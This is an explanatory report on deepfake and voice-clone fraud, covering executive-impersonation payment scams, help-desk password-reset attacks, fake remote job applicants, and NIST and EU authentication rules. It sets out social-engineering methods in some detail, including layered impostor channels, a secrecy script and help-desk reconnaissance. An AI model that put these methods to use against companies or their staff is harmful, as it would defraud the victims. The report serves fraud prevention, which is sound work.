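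That answer also describes a second case, from May 2024. A staff member at a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer of the British head office. After a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes with the impostor, the staff member sent almost HK$4 million. The police think this impostor, too, was playing altered footage. A recording would be hard to mistake for a live conversation for that long, so either the police are wrong about the method or the employee expected to say very little.

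The US Department of Justice alleges that senior staff at a telecommunications company's American subsidiary hid an employee's departure and, from August 2020 to May 2025, had the salary paid into an account they controlled. When the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, the defendants allegedly found someone to impersonate the employee. Human resources then requested a video call, and the impostor appeared with the employee's face, generated by an AI program. A few years earlier, asking for video would probably have ended the fraud.

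### A voice the chairman knew

In February 2026 fraudsters persuaded the chairman of Fideuram to have about €95 million sent abroad. Fideuram is the private-banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank, and manages about €450 billion. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the fraud on 25 September, and two unnamed sources gave a matching account in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Both banks declined to comment.

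The Fideuram fraud started with a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a deal overseas. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) explains that the request was believable partly because the message hinted at technical problems that prevented Intesa from paying directly, which gave a reason to go through a subsidiary. The sum, near €100 million, was also normal for such a deal.

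The chairman then received a phone call from a man who seemed to be the managing partner of a large law firm's Italian office. The chairman knew the lawyer personally and recognised his voice, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). The real lawyer knew nothing about the call. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then gave the names of companies and the numbers of foreign accounts. The chairman told the finance director to make the payments, and the money went mainly to China and Hong Kong.

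The fraudsters needed voice-cloning software only to back up a WhatsApp message that would have been weak evidence by itself. They cloned the voice of a third person, which gave the chairman reason to feel that two people had independently confirmed the deal. In fact, the message, the emails and the cloned voice all came from one group of fraudsters, who had chosen all three channels.

The finance director's position was even harder. The instruction really did come from the chairman, who would have confirmed it in good faith, but mistakenly, if called. A second approver in that position has to check with the person who first made the request, in this case by calling Intesa's chief executive on a number the bank already had. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that anyone did this before the money left.

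Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm after the transfers. A Chinese bank blocked and returned more than €40 million, and magistrates in Milan and Lisbon traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank, where a judge froze it. About €36 million was still missing in September, after passing through several accounts and into cryptocurrency. Reuters puts the recovered sum at roughly €53 million, while il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives €59 million. The lower figure matches the Chinese and Portuguese sums if the Chinese bank returned exactly €40 million, and the higher one is €95 million minus the missing €36 million.

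### The chief executive and the lawyer

In November 2026 American prosecutors described almost the same sequence on a larger scale. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the indictment of three people accused of taking about $129 million from companies. None has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one deny them, according to Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026).

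*Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the alleged method. An impostor posing as the chief executive contacted an employee, usually in the accounts department, asked for help with a confidential transaction, and told them to contact lawyers at a big international firm who were supposedly working on the deal. One defendant mostly played the lawyers, who then gave the employee an account to pay. Investigators have a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" for persuading victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

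Heaton, who runs a British technology consultancy, argues that the second voice was there to stop anyone checking. The script supports this, because lawyers ask people to keep deals secret. A lawyer's request for silence therefore sounds like professional caution, while the same request from a chief executive in a hurry might seem odd.

The case also helps show that cloning matters when the target may know the voice. Few accounts clerks know what a partner at an international law firm sounds like, so a confident actor could play that part without software. But the clerk may have heard the chief executive speak at company meetings. At Fideuram, however, the chief executive appeared only in text, and the fraudsters cloned the lawyer's voice because they chose to put the lawyer on the phone.

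Impostors took millions in earlier Italian frauds without cloned voices. Il Giornale lists €5.5 million taken from the gambling company Sisal and €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, and treats the cloned voice as the new element at Fideuram. Cloning seems to have let impostors convincingly impersonate more people, particularly those the victim knows.

### Attempts that failed and money that came back

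In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential acquisition. The executive then received a call in a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent, but noticed that the intonation was slightly mechanical. When the executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

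The question worked because its answer was recent, private and of no interest to anyone else. Jonathan Marks, a forensic accountant at BDO, recommends this approach in the Journal of Accountancy, arguing that fraudsters can't copy shared personal experiences. But a fraudster who has been reading the executive's messages might have seen the book mentioned there. Questioning a chief executive also takes confidence, and the Ferrari employee was senior enough to do it.

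Fraudsters tried a more elaborate scheme on the advertising group WPP, the Guardian reported in May 2024. They set up a WhatsApp account with a photograph of the chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting. In the meeting, they used a cloned voice and YouTube footage of another executive, and impersonated Read off camera through the chat window. They asked the head of one of WPP's agencies to set up a new business, in an attempt to get money and personal details. WPP credited the vigilance of its staff, which explains little about how they detected the fraud.

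In March 2025, a finance director at a multinational company in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, joined a video call with what looked like the chief executive and other colleagues, and transferred about US$499,000. When the impostors asked for another US$1.4 million, the director became suspicious and raised the alarm. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money within days. The second request helped the recovery, because without it the fraudsters would have had longer to move the money.

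The Journal of Accountancy, citing China Daily, describes a smaller case from 2024. A finance employee in Shaanxi province sent 1.86 million yuan (about $258,000) after seeing a video of her boss. She then phoned the boss to verify the transaction and learned it was false. Police arranged an emergency freeze on much of the money.

| Target | What exposed the fraud | When | What happened to the money |
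|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari | A question about a book | During the call | None sent |
| Singapore company | A second, larger request | After one transfer | About US$499,000 sent, recovered |
| Shaanxi employee | A phone call to the real boss | After the transfer | 1.86 million yuan sent, much of it frozen |
| Fideuram | The bank's internal controls | After a series of transfers | €95 million sent, over half recovered or seized |
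| Arup | A check with head office | After 15 transfers in a week | HK$200 million sent, no recovery announced |

Speed seems to matter a great deal for recovery, because the receiving bank can block money only while it is still in the account, but it isn't the whole explanation. Fideuram noticed quickly, according to Reuters, and still lost more than a third of the sum to cryptocurrency. Arup's money went to banks in the same city as the employee who sent it.

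### Cases nobody hears about

These cases are the ones that reached the press, and companies have good reasons to keep such frauds quiet. The fraud at Fideuram stayed private for seven months. When the chairman resigned in March 2026, the official explanation was personal reasons, and that might still be the explanation if Corriere della Sera had not found out about the investigation. He is not a suspect.

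A day after that story, il Giornale reported two more Milan inquiries into cloned voices. In one, a bank manager authorised the payment of about €24 million in May 2026. Investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona after it had moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. In the other, a smaller institution lost about €2 million, some of which was later recovered in Croatia. Neither bank's name was published. Milan prosecutors had not linked the three cases, so they had at least three such inquiries open, none of which the public had heard of until September.

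Failed attempts are even less visible. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the three defendants in the New York case targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The article lists four of the losses: nearly $5 million at a Missouri hospital system, $5.2 million at a Florida pet food company, about $4.6 million at a Massachusetts mutual fund company and roughly $11.5 million at a British technology company. If their average of about $6.6 million were typical, $129 million would mean about 20 successful frauds, or at most 1% of the companies approached. The real number of victims is probably higher, since reporters tend to pick out large losses. Still, the great majority of targets must have ignored the approach or seen through it, and hardly any of them will appear in a study of what works.

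Readers can learn a lot from published cases about how a fraud can succeed, but almost nothing about how often it does. These cases also make the fakes look better than they are on average, because people deleted the unconvincing ones and those attempts were not published.

The other problem is that usually nobody proves AI was involved. Victims seldom record the call, so investigators rely on memories and messages. In the New York case, prosecutors allege that the defendants imitated voices "and/or images", without specifying which in each case. Reuters writes that fraudsters used AI to mimic an Italian minister's voice when they persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million in 2025, money that was later recovered. Il Giornale lists the same fraud among the precedents for the "leap" to a cloned voice at Fideuram. That contradicts Reuters, unless il Giornale meant only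 that the Fideuram clone was better.

Victims, police and journalists all have some reason to say that a fraud used AI. Being fooled by a perfect copy is less embarrassing than being fooled by a stranger with a similar accent, and it makes a better headline. The evidence is fairly strong in the Arup case, because the company itself confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images. In many other cases, the evidence shows only that an impostor sounded right.

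### Whether people can tell

Laboratory experiments avoid both problems, because the researchers know which clips are fake and count every answer. In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, the median listener usually mistook a clone for the person it copied, and people judging whether a single clip was fake did only somewhat better than chance.

The people judging single clips also mistook a third of the real voices for fakes. This error gets less attention but matters more in an office, because an employee who acted on such doubts would turn away the real managing director one time in three, and would soon stop acting on them.

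Older work gives similar results. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 studies with more than 86,000 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, too close to 50% to rule out guessing. It was about 62% for audio and 57% for video, though these averages come from fewer studies and are less certain. Many of the studies used fakes that were already dated when the review appeared, so current fakes are unlikely to be easier to detect.

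In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Mai and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted the synthetic clips 73% of the time. Familiarising listeners with examples beforehand helped only a little. The figure in Barrington's study was lower, at 61%, but the clips, listeners and generators all differed, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that detection has declined. One would expect a decline, though, as the software improves.

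The participants were mostly judging strangers. Marks and others in the Journal of Accountancy think that employees who know each other well are more likely to notice a fake, which is plausible, since colleagues know each other's jokes and habitual phrases as well as their voices. But Fideuram's chairman knew the lawyer and still mistook the clone for him. Familiarity may even help the impostor, because people who know a voice well have heard it with a cold, on a bad line or from a car, and make allowances when it sounds different.

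Researchers could test whether employees can tell a manager's real voice from a clone by cloning the voices of real managers, with their consent, and placing both genuine and fake calls to their teams during an ordinary working day. Clay Kniepmann, another forensic accountant, recommends something similar as training, like the mock phishing emails that many companies already send. Companies that run such tests could learn more from publishing their pass rates than from another study of strangers reading sentences aloud.

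The people in these experiments also knew that some of the clips were fake. Arup's employee was suspicious before the meeting but was reassured during it, and most people who take a call from their boss aren't suspicious at all. Employees would therefore probably do no better with the same clips at work than the participants did, although a real conversation offers clues that a five-second clip doesn't.

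### What companies report

Surveys suggest that attempts are common. Shortly after the $25 million deepfake fraud at Arup became public, the consultancy Deloitte polled more than 1,000 executives. Nearly 26% said that their organisation had experienced one or two deepfake attacks in the previous 12 months, and 51.6% expected attacks on their organisation to grow in number and size over the next 12. Deloitte sells advice on fraud, and publicity about the Arup case may have influenced the answers. The results also depend on what respondents believed had happened, so they would exclude clones that nobody recognised and might include ordinary mimics.

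In a 2025 survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, whose members run company treasuries, 79% of organisations had faced attempted or actual payments fraud in the previous year. That figure includes forged cheques and fake emails as well as calls, so it shows how routinely finance teams deal with fraud but is a poor guide to how much of it involves a familiar voice.

Sumsub, which sells identity checks, found that deepfakes quadrupled between 2023 and 2024 and made up 7% of all fraud in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Companies like Sumsub mostly see people opening accounts with false faces, so these figures are weak evidence of how often clerks get calls from someone impersonating the chief executive.

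Companies have some cheap safeguards that don't depend on recognizing a voice, such as requiring the chief executive to give a code word before a transfer. Satish Lalchand of Deloitte describes this as adding a little friction. The extra step mainly inconveniences senior people, who are best able to have it removed, and fraudsters often begin by explaining why a transaction has to skip the usual steps.

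### Official loss figures

Police statistics mostly classify fraud by the type of deception, not the technology used. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $2.8 billion in losses to business email compromise in 2024. Despite its name, the category includes cases in which the impostor also phoned or appeared on video, but the total doesn't show how many. By comparison, the New York case involved $129 million over a little more than a year and a half, or about $80 million a year. That is roughly 3% of the FBI's annual figure, though some of the victims were outside the United States.

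The most quoted forecast, from Deloitte, is that fraud enabled by generative AI will cost the United States $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure can't be a count of AI fraud, because it is almost as large as the $12.5 billion the FBI recorded that year for all internet crime, most of which needed no AI. The forecast is better read as a guess at how quickly fraud in general might grow with AI's help.

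Hong Kong's police are unusual in having kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023. By 31 May 2024 they had received three cases. Two were the false video meetings, and the third involved a gang that used face-swapping software to apply for loans totalling HK$200,000 in other people's names. The legislator who asked for the figures had cited a study reporting that deepfake scams in Hong Kong were up tenfold in the first quarter of 2024 from a year earlier. Three cases in 17 months don't support that claim, although the police count would miss companies that didn't report the fraud.

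The three cases add up to about HK$204 million, and Arup accounts for 98% of it. Hong Kong recorded 31,843 technology crimes in the first 11 months of 2023, with losses of HK$5.1 billion. Arup's loss in one week was equal to about 4% of that amount. If the employee had not phoned head office, or if Arup had not reported the fraud, the official total for deepfake fraud would have been a little over HK$4 million.

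## Help-desk resets and remote hiring

An impostor who calls a company's IT help desk is trying to get an employee's login. If the agent hands it over, the impostor can use the company's computers as that employee. This differs from fraud in which a fake boss fools a finance clerk, because the clerk makes that payment with a genuine login.

### The reset call

Every company has to let employees back into their accounts when they forget a password or lose a phone. Typically the employee calls the help desk, which a contractor often runs, and gives a name or username. The agent asks a few questions, such as the employee number or the manager's name, then sets a temporary password and reads it out. If the caller has also lost the phone that approves their logins, the agent removes it from the account and the caller registers a new one.

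An impostor who calls a help desk can do the most damage by getting the agent to register a new phone. A phone-based second factor proves only that the person logging in holds the registered phone, so after the change the codes go to the impostor. Even a passkey gives no protection if an agent will delete it and let the caller register another. Many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens email, files and dozens of other systems, so one reset can give the impostor access to all of them.

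A company's login is therefore only as strong as its reset procedure. Suppose an impostor has one chance in a million of getting past the login and one in 50 of persuading a help-desk agent. The impostor will ring the help desk, and can ring again. If each call were independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 calls would be

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

Real callers probably do better, because they learn from each call. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that agencies from four countries updated in July 2025, describes how one criminal group does this. Its members first call to find out what a help desk requires for a reset. They then call employees and the help desk to collect those details for one person before asking for the reset. They fill gaps from social media, leaked databases and commercial data services.

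### What the agent hears

A caller's voice affects how a help-desk agent handles the call, even if the written procedure never mentions it. The agent is likely to ask extra questions if the caller's accent or apparent age doesn't fit the record, and may ask fewer if the caller sounds right, knows the company's jargon and is politely annoyed about missing a meeting. This is informal proof of identity, but it is weaker than recognising a colleague, because an agent who serves tens of thousands of people has probably never heard this employee before. The agent can judge only whether the caller sounds like someone who could be that employee.

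At a large help desk, a cloned voice adds little to what a confident stranger of about the right age can do. It would help more at a small company, or when the impostor poses as a chief executive whose voice everyone knows. It would also help if the agent accepts a manager's word over the phone and the impostor poses as the manager.

Help-desk agents also have a reason to be lenient about identity checks. Their job is to get people back to work and, as on a bank's phone line, a wrongly refused caller complains long before anyone notices an impostor.

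The same group also calls employees pretending to be the help desk. The FBI and CISA say its members have persuaded people to share one-time codes and install remote-access software. Once inside a company, they read its internal messages to see whether anyone has noticed them, and they frequently join the conference calls where staff plan the response. An intruder with a working account who sounds plausible can apparently go unnoticed on these calls, so a security team should check who is present before it discusses anything.

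### Clorox and the recorded calls

Victims of cloned-voice fraud seldom have a recording, but Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, has recordings of calls to its help desk, which the contractor Cognizant had run for more than a decade. In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant over an intrusion in August 2023 and included partial transcripts of the calls in its complaint.

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports Clorox's claim that, from January 2023, agents were supposed to send callers to MyID, a tool employees used to verify their identity and reset their own passwords. Clorox says that if MyID was unavailable, agents were supposed to ask for the manager's name and the account username.

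On 11 August a caller asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a company that sells single sign-on. The agent asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both. The caller then said the Microsoft second factor wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls the same day, the impostor had the second factor and the Okta login reset again, and got the agent to change the phone number that received login codes by text.

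The impostor used this account to pick out a second employee, who worked in IT security. In more calls to the help desk, the impostor got resets for that employee's account too, which had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intruder after three hours, but it had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Shops ran short of its products, and sales volume over the next six months was 6% lower.

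Clorox is suing Cognizant for $380 million, including $49 million it says it spent on repairs. Insurers have paid Clorox $100 million. Cognizant answers that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's security. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). No court has yet decided whether Clorox's account of the calls is right.

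In its complaint, quoted by SecurityWeek, Clorox says the criminal "just called" and asked for credentials, without any clever deception. *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes transcripts in which the caller says "I don't have a password, so I can't connect" and the agent offers to provide one. A specialist in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, told the reporters that this apparent ease did not necessarily mean the hackers were unskilled, since they had just tried what typically works.

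Clorox's rules might not have protected it even if the agents had followed them. An impostor can say that MyID isn't working, and can easily find a manager's name on a networking site and guess a username from an email address. Another rule, that agents email the employee and the employee's manager after each reset, looks more useful in hindsight. Those emails would have warned two people who didn't need to judge anyone's voice, but Clorox says the agent on the first employee's calls never sent them.

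### Marks & Spencer and the Co-op

Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer, told members of Parliament on 8 July 2025 that intruders had got into the company's systems on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" that partly involved a third party, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said they didn't just ask for a new password but "appeared as an individual, with their details". He didn't say which details they had or what the identity check required. He added that 50,000 people work on the company's systems and that an attacker has to be lucky with only one of them.

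M&S noticed the intruders two days later, on Easter Saturday. It shut down many of its systems to protect them, and the shutdown caused much of the damage to its trade. According to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026), online clothing orders stopped for seven weeks and click-and-collect for nearly four.

Norman told the MPs to expect about £300 million less profit before insurance, and the accounts came out close to that. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) gives an adjusted profit of £671.4 million, down from £881.1 million the year before. The lower figure includes £100 million of insurance money, without which the fall would have been about £310 million. The match is partly luck, because higher taxes and other costs account for some of the fall, and growth in food sales hid some of the harm. The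 adjusted figure also leaves out £131.3 million that the company spent on the incident.

Norman estimated that M&S lost about £10 million in profit for each week its website was down, or about £70 million over seven weeks. Most of the total loss must therefore have come from less obvious sources, such as wasted food and clothes that M&S had to mark down because they reached the shops late.

The Co-op gave the clearest description of an impostor passing an agent's identity check. Rob Elsey, its chief digital officer, told the same Business and Trade Sub-Committee hearing that the criminals impersonated a colleague and correctly answered several security questions to get the account reset. They began to misuse it about an hour later, on 25 April.

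The Co-op's monitoring software raised the alarm within minutes. Staff locked accounts and cut off remote access over the weekend, but the following Thursday they found software inside the network trying to contact the attackers' website. They isolated that part of the network and rebuilt about 40 important machines, which kept the criminals from deploying ransomware (software that scrambles files until the victim pays). The intruders had already copied names, contact details and dates of birth. City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* (2026) says the intruders took the data of all 6.5 million members.

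Co-op (2026) estimated that the attack reduced its revenue by £285 million and its profit by £107 million. The profit loss consists of £86 million in lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs. City AM lists those two amounts as if they were additional to the £107 million, which would double the loss.

The two retailers' evidence suggests that detecting a bad reset quickly limits the harm but doesn't prevent all of it. The Co-op spotted the misuse almost at once, never engaged with the attackers and kept its online business running. It still went two weeks without normal stock ordering and lost customers to other shops.

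### MGM Resorts

The September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, the largest casino operator on the Las Vegas Strip, shut down many services at its hotels. It is the most cited case, but also the one with the least evidence about the call. According to a popular account, the hackers found an employee on LinkedIn, called the help desk and were in after ten minutes. That account spread from a social-media post by vx-underground, a group that collects malware, and seems to be the hackers' own version. It fits what the FBI and CISA describe, but hackers have reasons to make a break-in sound easy. Caesars, a rival casino company attacked around the same time, did tell investors that the intruders had used social engineering on an outsourced IT support company.

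The cost is much better documented. MGM told investors the attack would reduce its profit by about $100 million and that it had spent just under $10 million on consultants and lawyers (Palmeri 2023). Its hotels were 88% full that month, compared with 93% a year earlier, and it expected insurance to cover the losses, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *MGM cyberattack compromised personal information, cost company at least $110 million*.

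MGM Resorts' *Notice of Data Breach* (2023) reported that intruders had taken customers' names, phone numbers, addresses, dates of birth and driving-licence numbers. Many help desks and call centres ask callers for these details. Those customers work at other companies, so an attacker can use data stolen from one company to answer the questions for a reset at another.

| Company | What the caller had to prove | What followed | Reported cost | Cloned voice |
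|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM Resorts, 2023 | Unknown | Hotel services down, customer data taken | About $110 million | No evidence of one |
| Clorox, 2023 | Nothing, according to Clorox | Manufacturing paused, products short in shops | $380 million claimed | No, the caller simply asked |
| Marks & Spencer, 2025 | An employee's details | Online clothing orders stopped for seven weeks | About £300 million in profit before insurance, by its own estimate | None mentioned |
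| Co-op, 2025 | Answers to security questions | Members' data copied, back-office systems down for two weeks | £107 million in profit | None mentioned |

None of the four companies has said that the impostor used a cloned voice. At Clorox and the Co-op, the known facts explain the break-in without one. The identity checks were weak or agents skipped them, so anyone who had done some reading could have passed in their own voice. Even a perfect deepfake detector on the phone line would have let such a caller through.

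There may be many more such cases. Norman told the MPs that, according to M&S's information, two large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them. He supported a legal duty to report. Without one, the public learns mainly about attacks that visibly affect a company's customers.

### How reset procedures are changing

Warnings were public before most of these intrusions. In August 2023 Okta told its customers that callers were persuading help desks to remove all second authentication factors from the accounts of highly privileged users. It suggested that help desks first check the caller visually or get the line manager's approval. In January 2024 the American Hospital Association, whose members had received similar calls, advised help desks to call the employee back on the number on record and possibly contact the supervisor. It also suggested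 a video call in which the employee holds up an identity document while the agent takes a screenshot. One large health system had already begun requiring staff to come to the help desk in person.

After the attacks on the retailers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advised organisations in May 2025 to review how their help desks verify callers' identities before resetting passwords, particularly for accounts with the most access.

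Checking a request with the caller's manager is a much stronger test than asking the caller to name the manager, provided that the agent places the call and uses the number in the staff directory. If the agent instead lets the caller put the manager on the line, the agent must again judge a voice, and an attacker has a reason to clone the manager's. The manager should also speak to the employee before agreeing. Otherwise the manager may approve the request because it sounds reasonable, much as Fideuram's finance director acted on an instruction that the chairman had given in good faith.

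Calling the employee back doesn't always work. Many people ask for a reset because they've lost the phone the help desk would call. The call may also reach a criminal, since the FBI and CISA describe criminals persuading phone companies to move a victim's number to a SIM card the criminals hold.

Some companies now ask the caller for a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. This has the weaknesses of any remote face check. But unlike a bank opening an account for a stranger, an employer usually has its own photograph of the employee, from the staff pass, and can compare the selfie with that instead of relying on a document the caller supplies.

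Checking identity in person defeats voice clones, injected video and stolen personal information. It suits a hospital or a head office better than a company whose staff work from home in 30 countries. A retailer could manage it more easily than most, since an M&S employee, for example, can show a staff pass to a manager at one of about 1,000 sites.

A company can avoid the phone call for people who have lost only one of their devices. Microsoft's login software lets an administrator create a Temporary Access Pass, a time-limited code for registering a new phone or security key. An employee who is still signed in on a company laptop can request the pass from there, so the company relies on a login it has already checked. The company loses this benefit if agents also read out passes to any caller who seems to need one.

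Administrators need a stricter rule that bans resetting their accounts by phone. At Clorox, the intruder got into a second account by finding an employee with more access and using the same trick on the same help desk. A company has few administrators, so requiring them to come to an office or have two colleagues vouch for them adds little work.

Extra checks for everyone else needn't be expensive either. If 50,000 employees each replaced a login device every two years, and a proper check took an agent ten minutes longer, the 25,000 checks a year would add about 4,200 hours of work, enough for two or three people. These figures are invented and leave out the time employees spend waiting. For comparison, M&S was losing £10 million a week while its website was down.

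A company can also delay a reset and notify the employee on every device and address already on file. The Co-op's intruders waited about an hour before misusing the account, so the real employee would have had that long to cancel the reset using a button in the message.

Official advice doesn't always put these measures first. The opening page of the FBI and CISA advisory recommends keeping offline backups, enforcing phishing-resistant logins and controlling which programs can run. These are sensible, but a help desk that replaces login devices on request can undo the protection of phishing-resistant logins. The National Law Review, commenting on the advisory, adds that contractors who cover the help desk after hours also need to know these methods. At night an agent may be working alone, with no manager awake to consult.

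Figures on adoption are scarce. Few companies publish their reset rules, and publishing them would help impostors prepare. Written rules are also poor evidence of what help desks do, as Clorox found. A better measure would be test calls, in which a company pays someone to ring its help desk and ask for a reset. The Co-op had already hired outsiders to play a criminal gang, but the impostor still got through.

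### Applicants who are someone else

Remote hiring poses the same problem at an earlier stage. A new employee receives a first password, a laptop and a second factor from people who have met them only on a screen. The company also lacks the existing file it would have in a reset, and relies on information the applicant supplies.

The FBI warned in June 2022 that people were applying for remote jobs with stolen personal details and altered video or voices. Employers had noticed that lip movements didn't match the speech, or that they could hear a cough but not see it. Many of the jobs were in IT, and some gave access to customer records or company databases.

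North Korea runs the best-known operation of this kind. Its IT workers take remote jobs under other people's names and send the wages home. The US government says the money helps pay for weapons. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, received employers' laptops at her home and kept them running so that workers overseas appeared to be in the United States. The US Department of Justice said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

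KnowBe4, an American company that trains office staff to recognise scams, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer. It held four video interviews, checked references and ran a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The face on the calls matched the photograph on the application, but the photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The new employee began loading malicious software as soon as the company's laptop arrived. KnowBe4's security team noticed the same evening and isolated the machine. The company said the intruder had reached none of its data.

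The interviewers at KnowBe4 may well have seen the worker's real face. Comparing a face with a photograph proves little when the same person supplies both. Live face-swapping makes the problem worse because it lets one worker apply repeatedly to the same company as different people. In April 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a researcher with no experience of image manipulation had built a live deepfake usable in interviews in 70 minutes, on a five-year-old computer.

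Other applicants use a friend instead of software, having someone more skilled take the interview and then turning up for work themselves. In a survey of 3,000 job candidates by the consultancy Gartner, 6% admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone else pose as them. The true share may be higher, since people rarely confess to this. The survey doesn't show how many of those who admitted it got the job.

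Employers have begun to bring interviews back to the office. Gartner found in 2025 that about 72% of recruiting leaders were holding some interviews in person to combat fraud. In June of that year, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would include at least one in-person round. He mainly wanted to test applicants' basic skills, since remote candidates can get answers from an AI program during the interview. Employers are therefore returning to in-person interviews only partly because of false identities.

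An in-person interview links a face to a document at one moment. The employer still has to make sure that the same person starts the job and is still the one doing it later. In the American telecommunications case, staff allegedly kept a departed employee on the payroll for years. In the United States, KnowBe4 now sends a new employee's laptop to a nearby UPS shop, where the person collecting it has to show photo identification.

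## What standards and financial supervisors accept

KnowBe4 chose to have someone check photo identification at the UPS shop. Banks and government agencies have less freedom, because standards bodies and supervisors (the public authorities that oversee banks) decide which proofs of identity count. An American federal standard has banned voice comparison since 2025, while European guidance lets banks use a voice as one of the two proofs needed for an online payment.

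### The American federal ban

NIST published the final version of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok and colleagues, on 31 July 2025, replacing the March 2020 edition. The guidelines state that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." Capitalised "SHALL" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation. The ban has no exception for voice systems that score well in accuracy or liveness tests.

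Other biometrics, including face recognition, count only when used with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or a security key. The agency must also offer every user a way to log in without biometrics. A system must meet the limit of one false match in 10,000 for each demographic group, not just on average, using the same threshold for everyone. The previous edition allowed one in 1,000.

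NIST requires face recognition systems to test for presentation attacks, but only recommends this for fingerprints and irises. It also recommends that a system accept fewer than 7% of such attacks when tested. NIST therefore expects some fakes to get past the camera and relies on the physical authenticator to stop the attacker.

The guidelines cap failed attempts as well. After five in a row, or ten if the system has a good enough test for presentation attacks, each further try must wait at least 30 seconds. After 50 or 100 failures the system must switch biometrics off. A stranger who used all 50 tries would have about a 0.5% chance of a false match. Such limits would do much less against a clone. The weakest of the three cloning systems that Hong and colleagues tested passed 43.1% of the time, and if each try were independent, its chance of passing at least once in five would be

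$$1-(1-0.431)^5\approx 0.94$$

Repeated tries with one clone are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a limit meant to stop guessing gives little protection against someone using a clone.

NIST also recommends comparing biometrics on the user's own device, because comparing them on a central server allows attacks on a larger scale. This favours a phone's face unlock over a selfie sent to a bank.

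The guidelines bind US federal agencies when people log in to the agencies' online services. Private companies follow them by choice or because a contract requires it, and suppliers often test their products against the thresholds. The ban does not apply to Chase, Schwab or the credit unions that have recently adopted voice checks. It also does not cover informal proof, such as when a clerk pays because a caller sounds like the managing director.

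### What European rules count

The EU requires "strong customer authentication" when a customer logs in to a payment account online or makes an electronic payment. Under the EU's technical standard, the check must use "two or more elements" from the categories of knowledge, possession and inherence (something the customer is). In June 2019, the European Banking Authority (EBA) published an opinion listing traits that could count as inherence, including voice recognition, fingerprints, face geometry and the angle at which someone holds a phone. The EBA added that compliance depends on how a bank implements each one.

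The standard does include a quality test. Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU, and Article 8 of the British version, *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, requires "a very low probability of an unauthorised party being authenticated as the payer". A supervisor could read that as ruling out a voice check that cloned voices often pass. But the article gives no figure for "very low", and it covers devices and software the bank provides to the payer, which fits an app better than a telephone line.

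A draft of the EU's current payments directive, quoted in Lexgo's *Towards Strong Authentication for Electronic Payments*, required at least one element to be "non-reusable and non-replicable", with an exception for inherence (biometrics such as fingerprints). The exception was reasonable, since nobody can change their fingerprint after each payment, but it covered the category that AI has since made much easier to copy. The final directive of 2015 dropped the phrase and required only that the elements be independent, so that breaching one does not weaken the other.

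A new EU law, the Payment Services Regulation, is close to adoption. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the law would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028.

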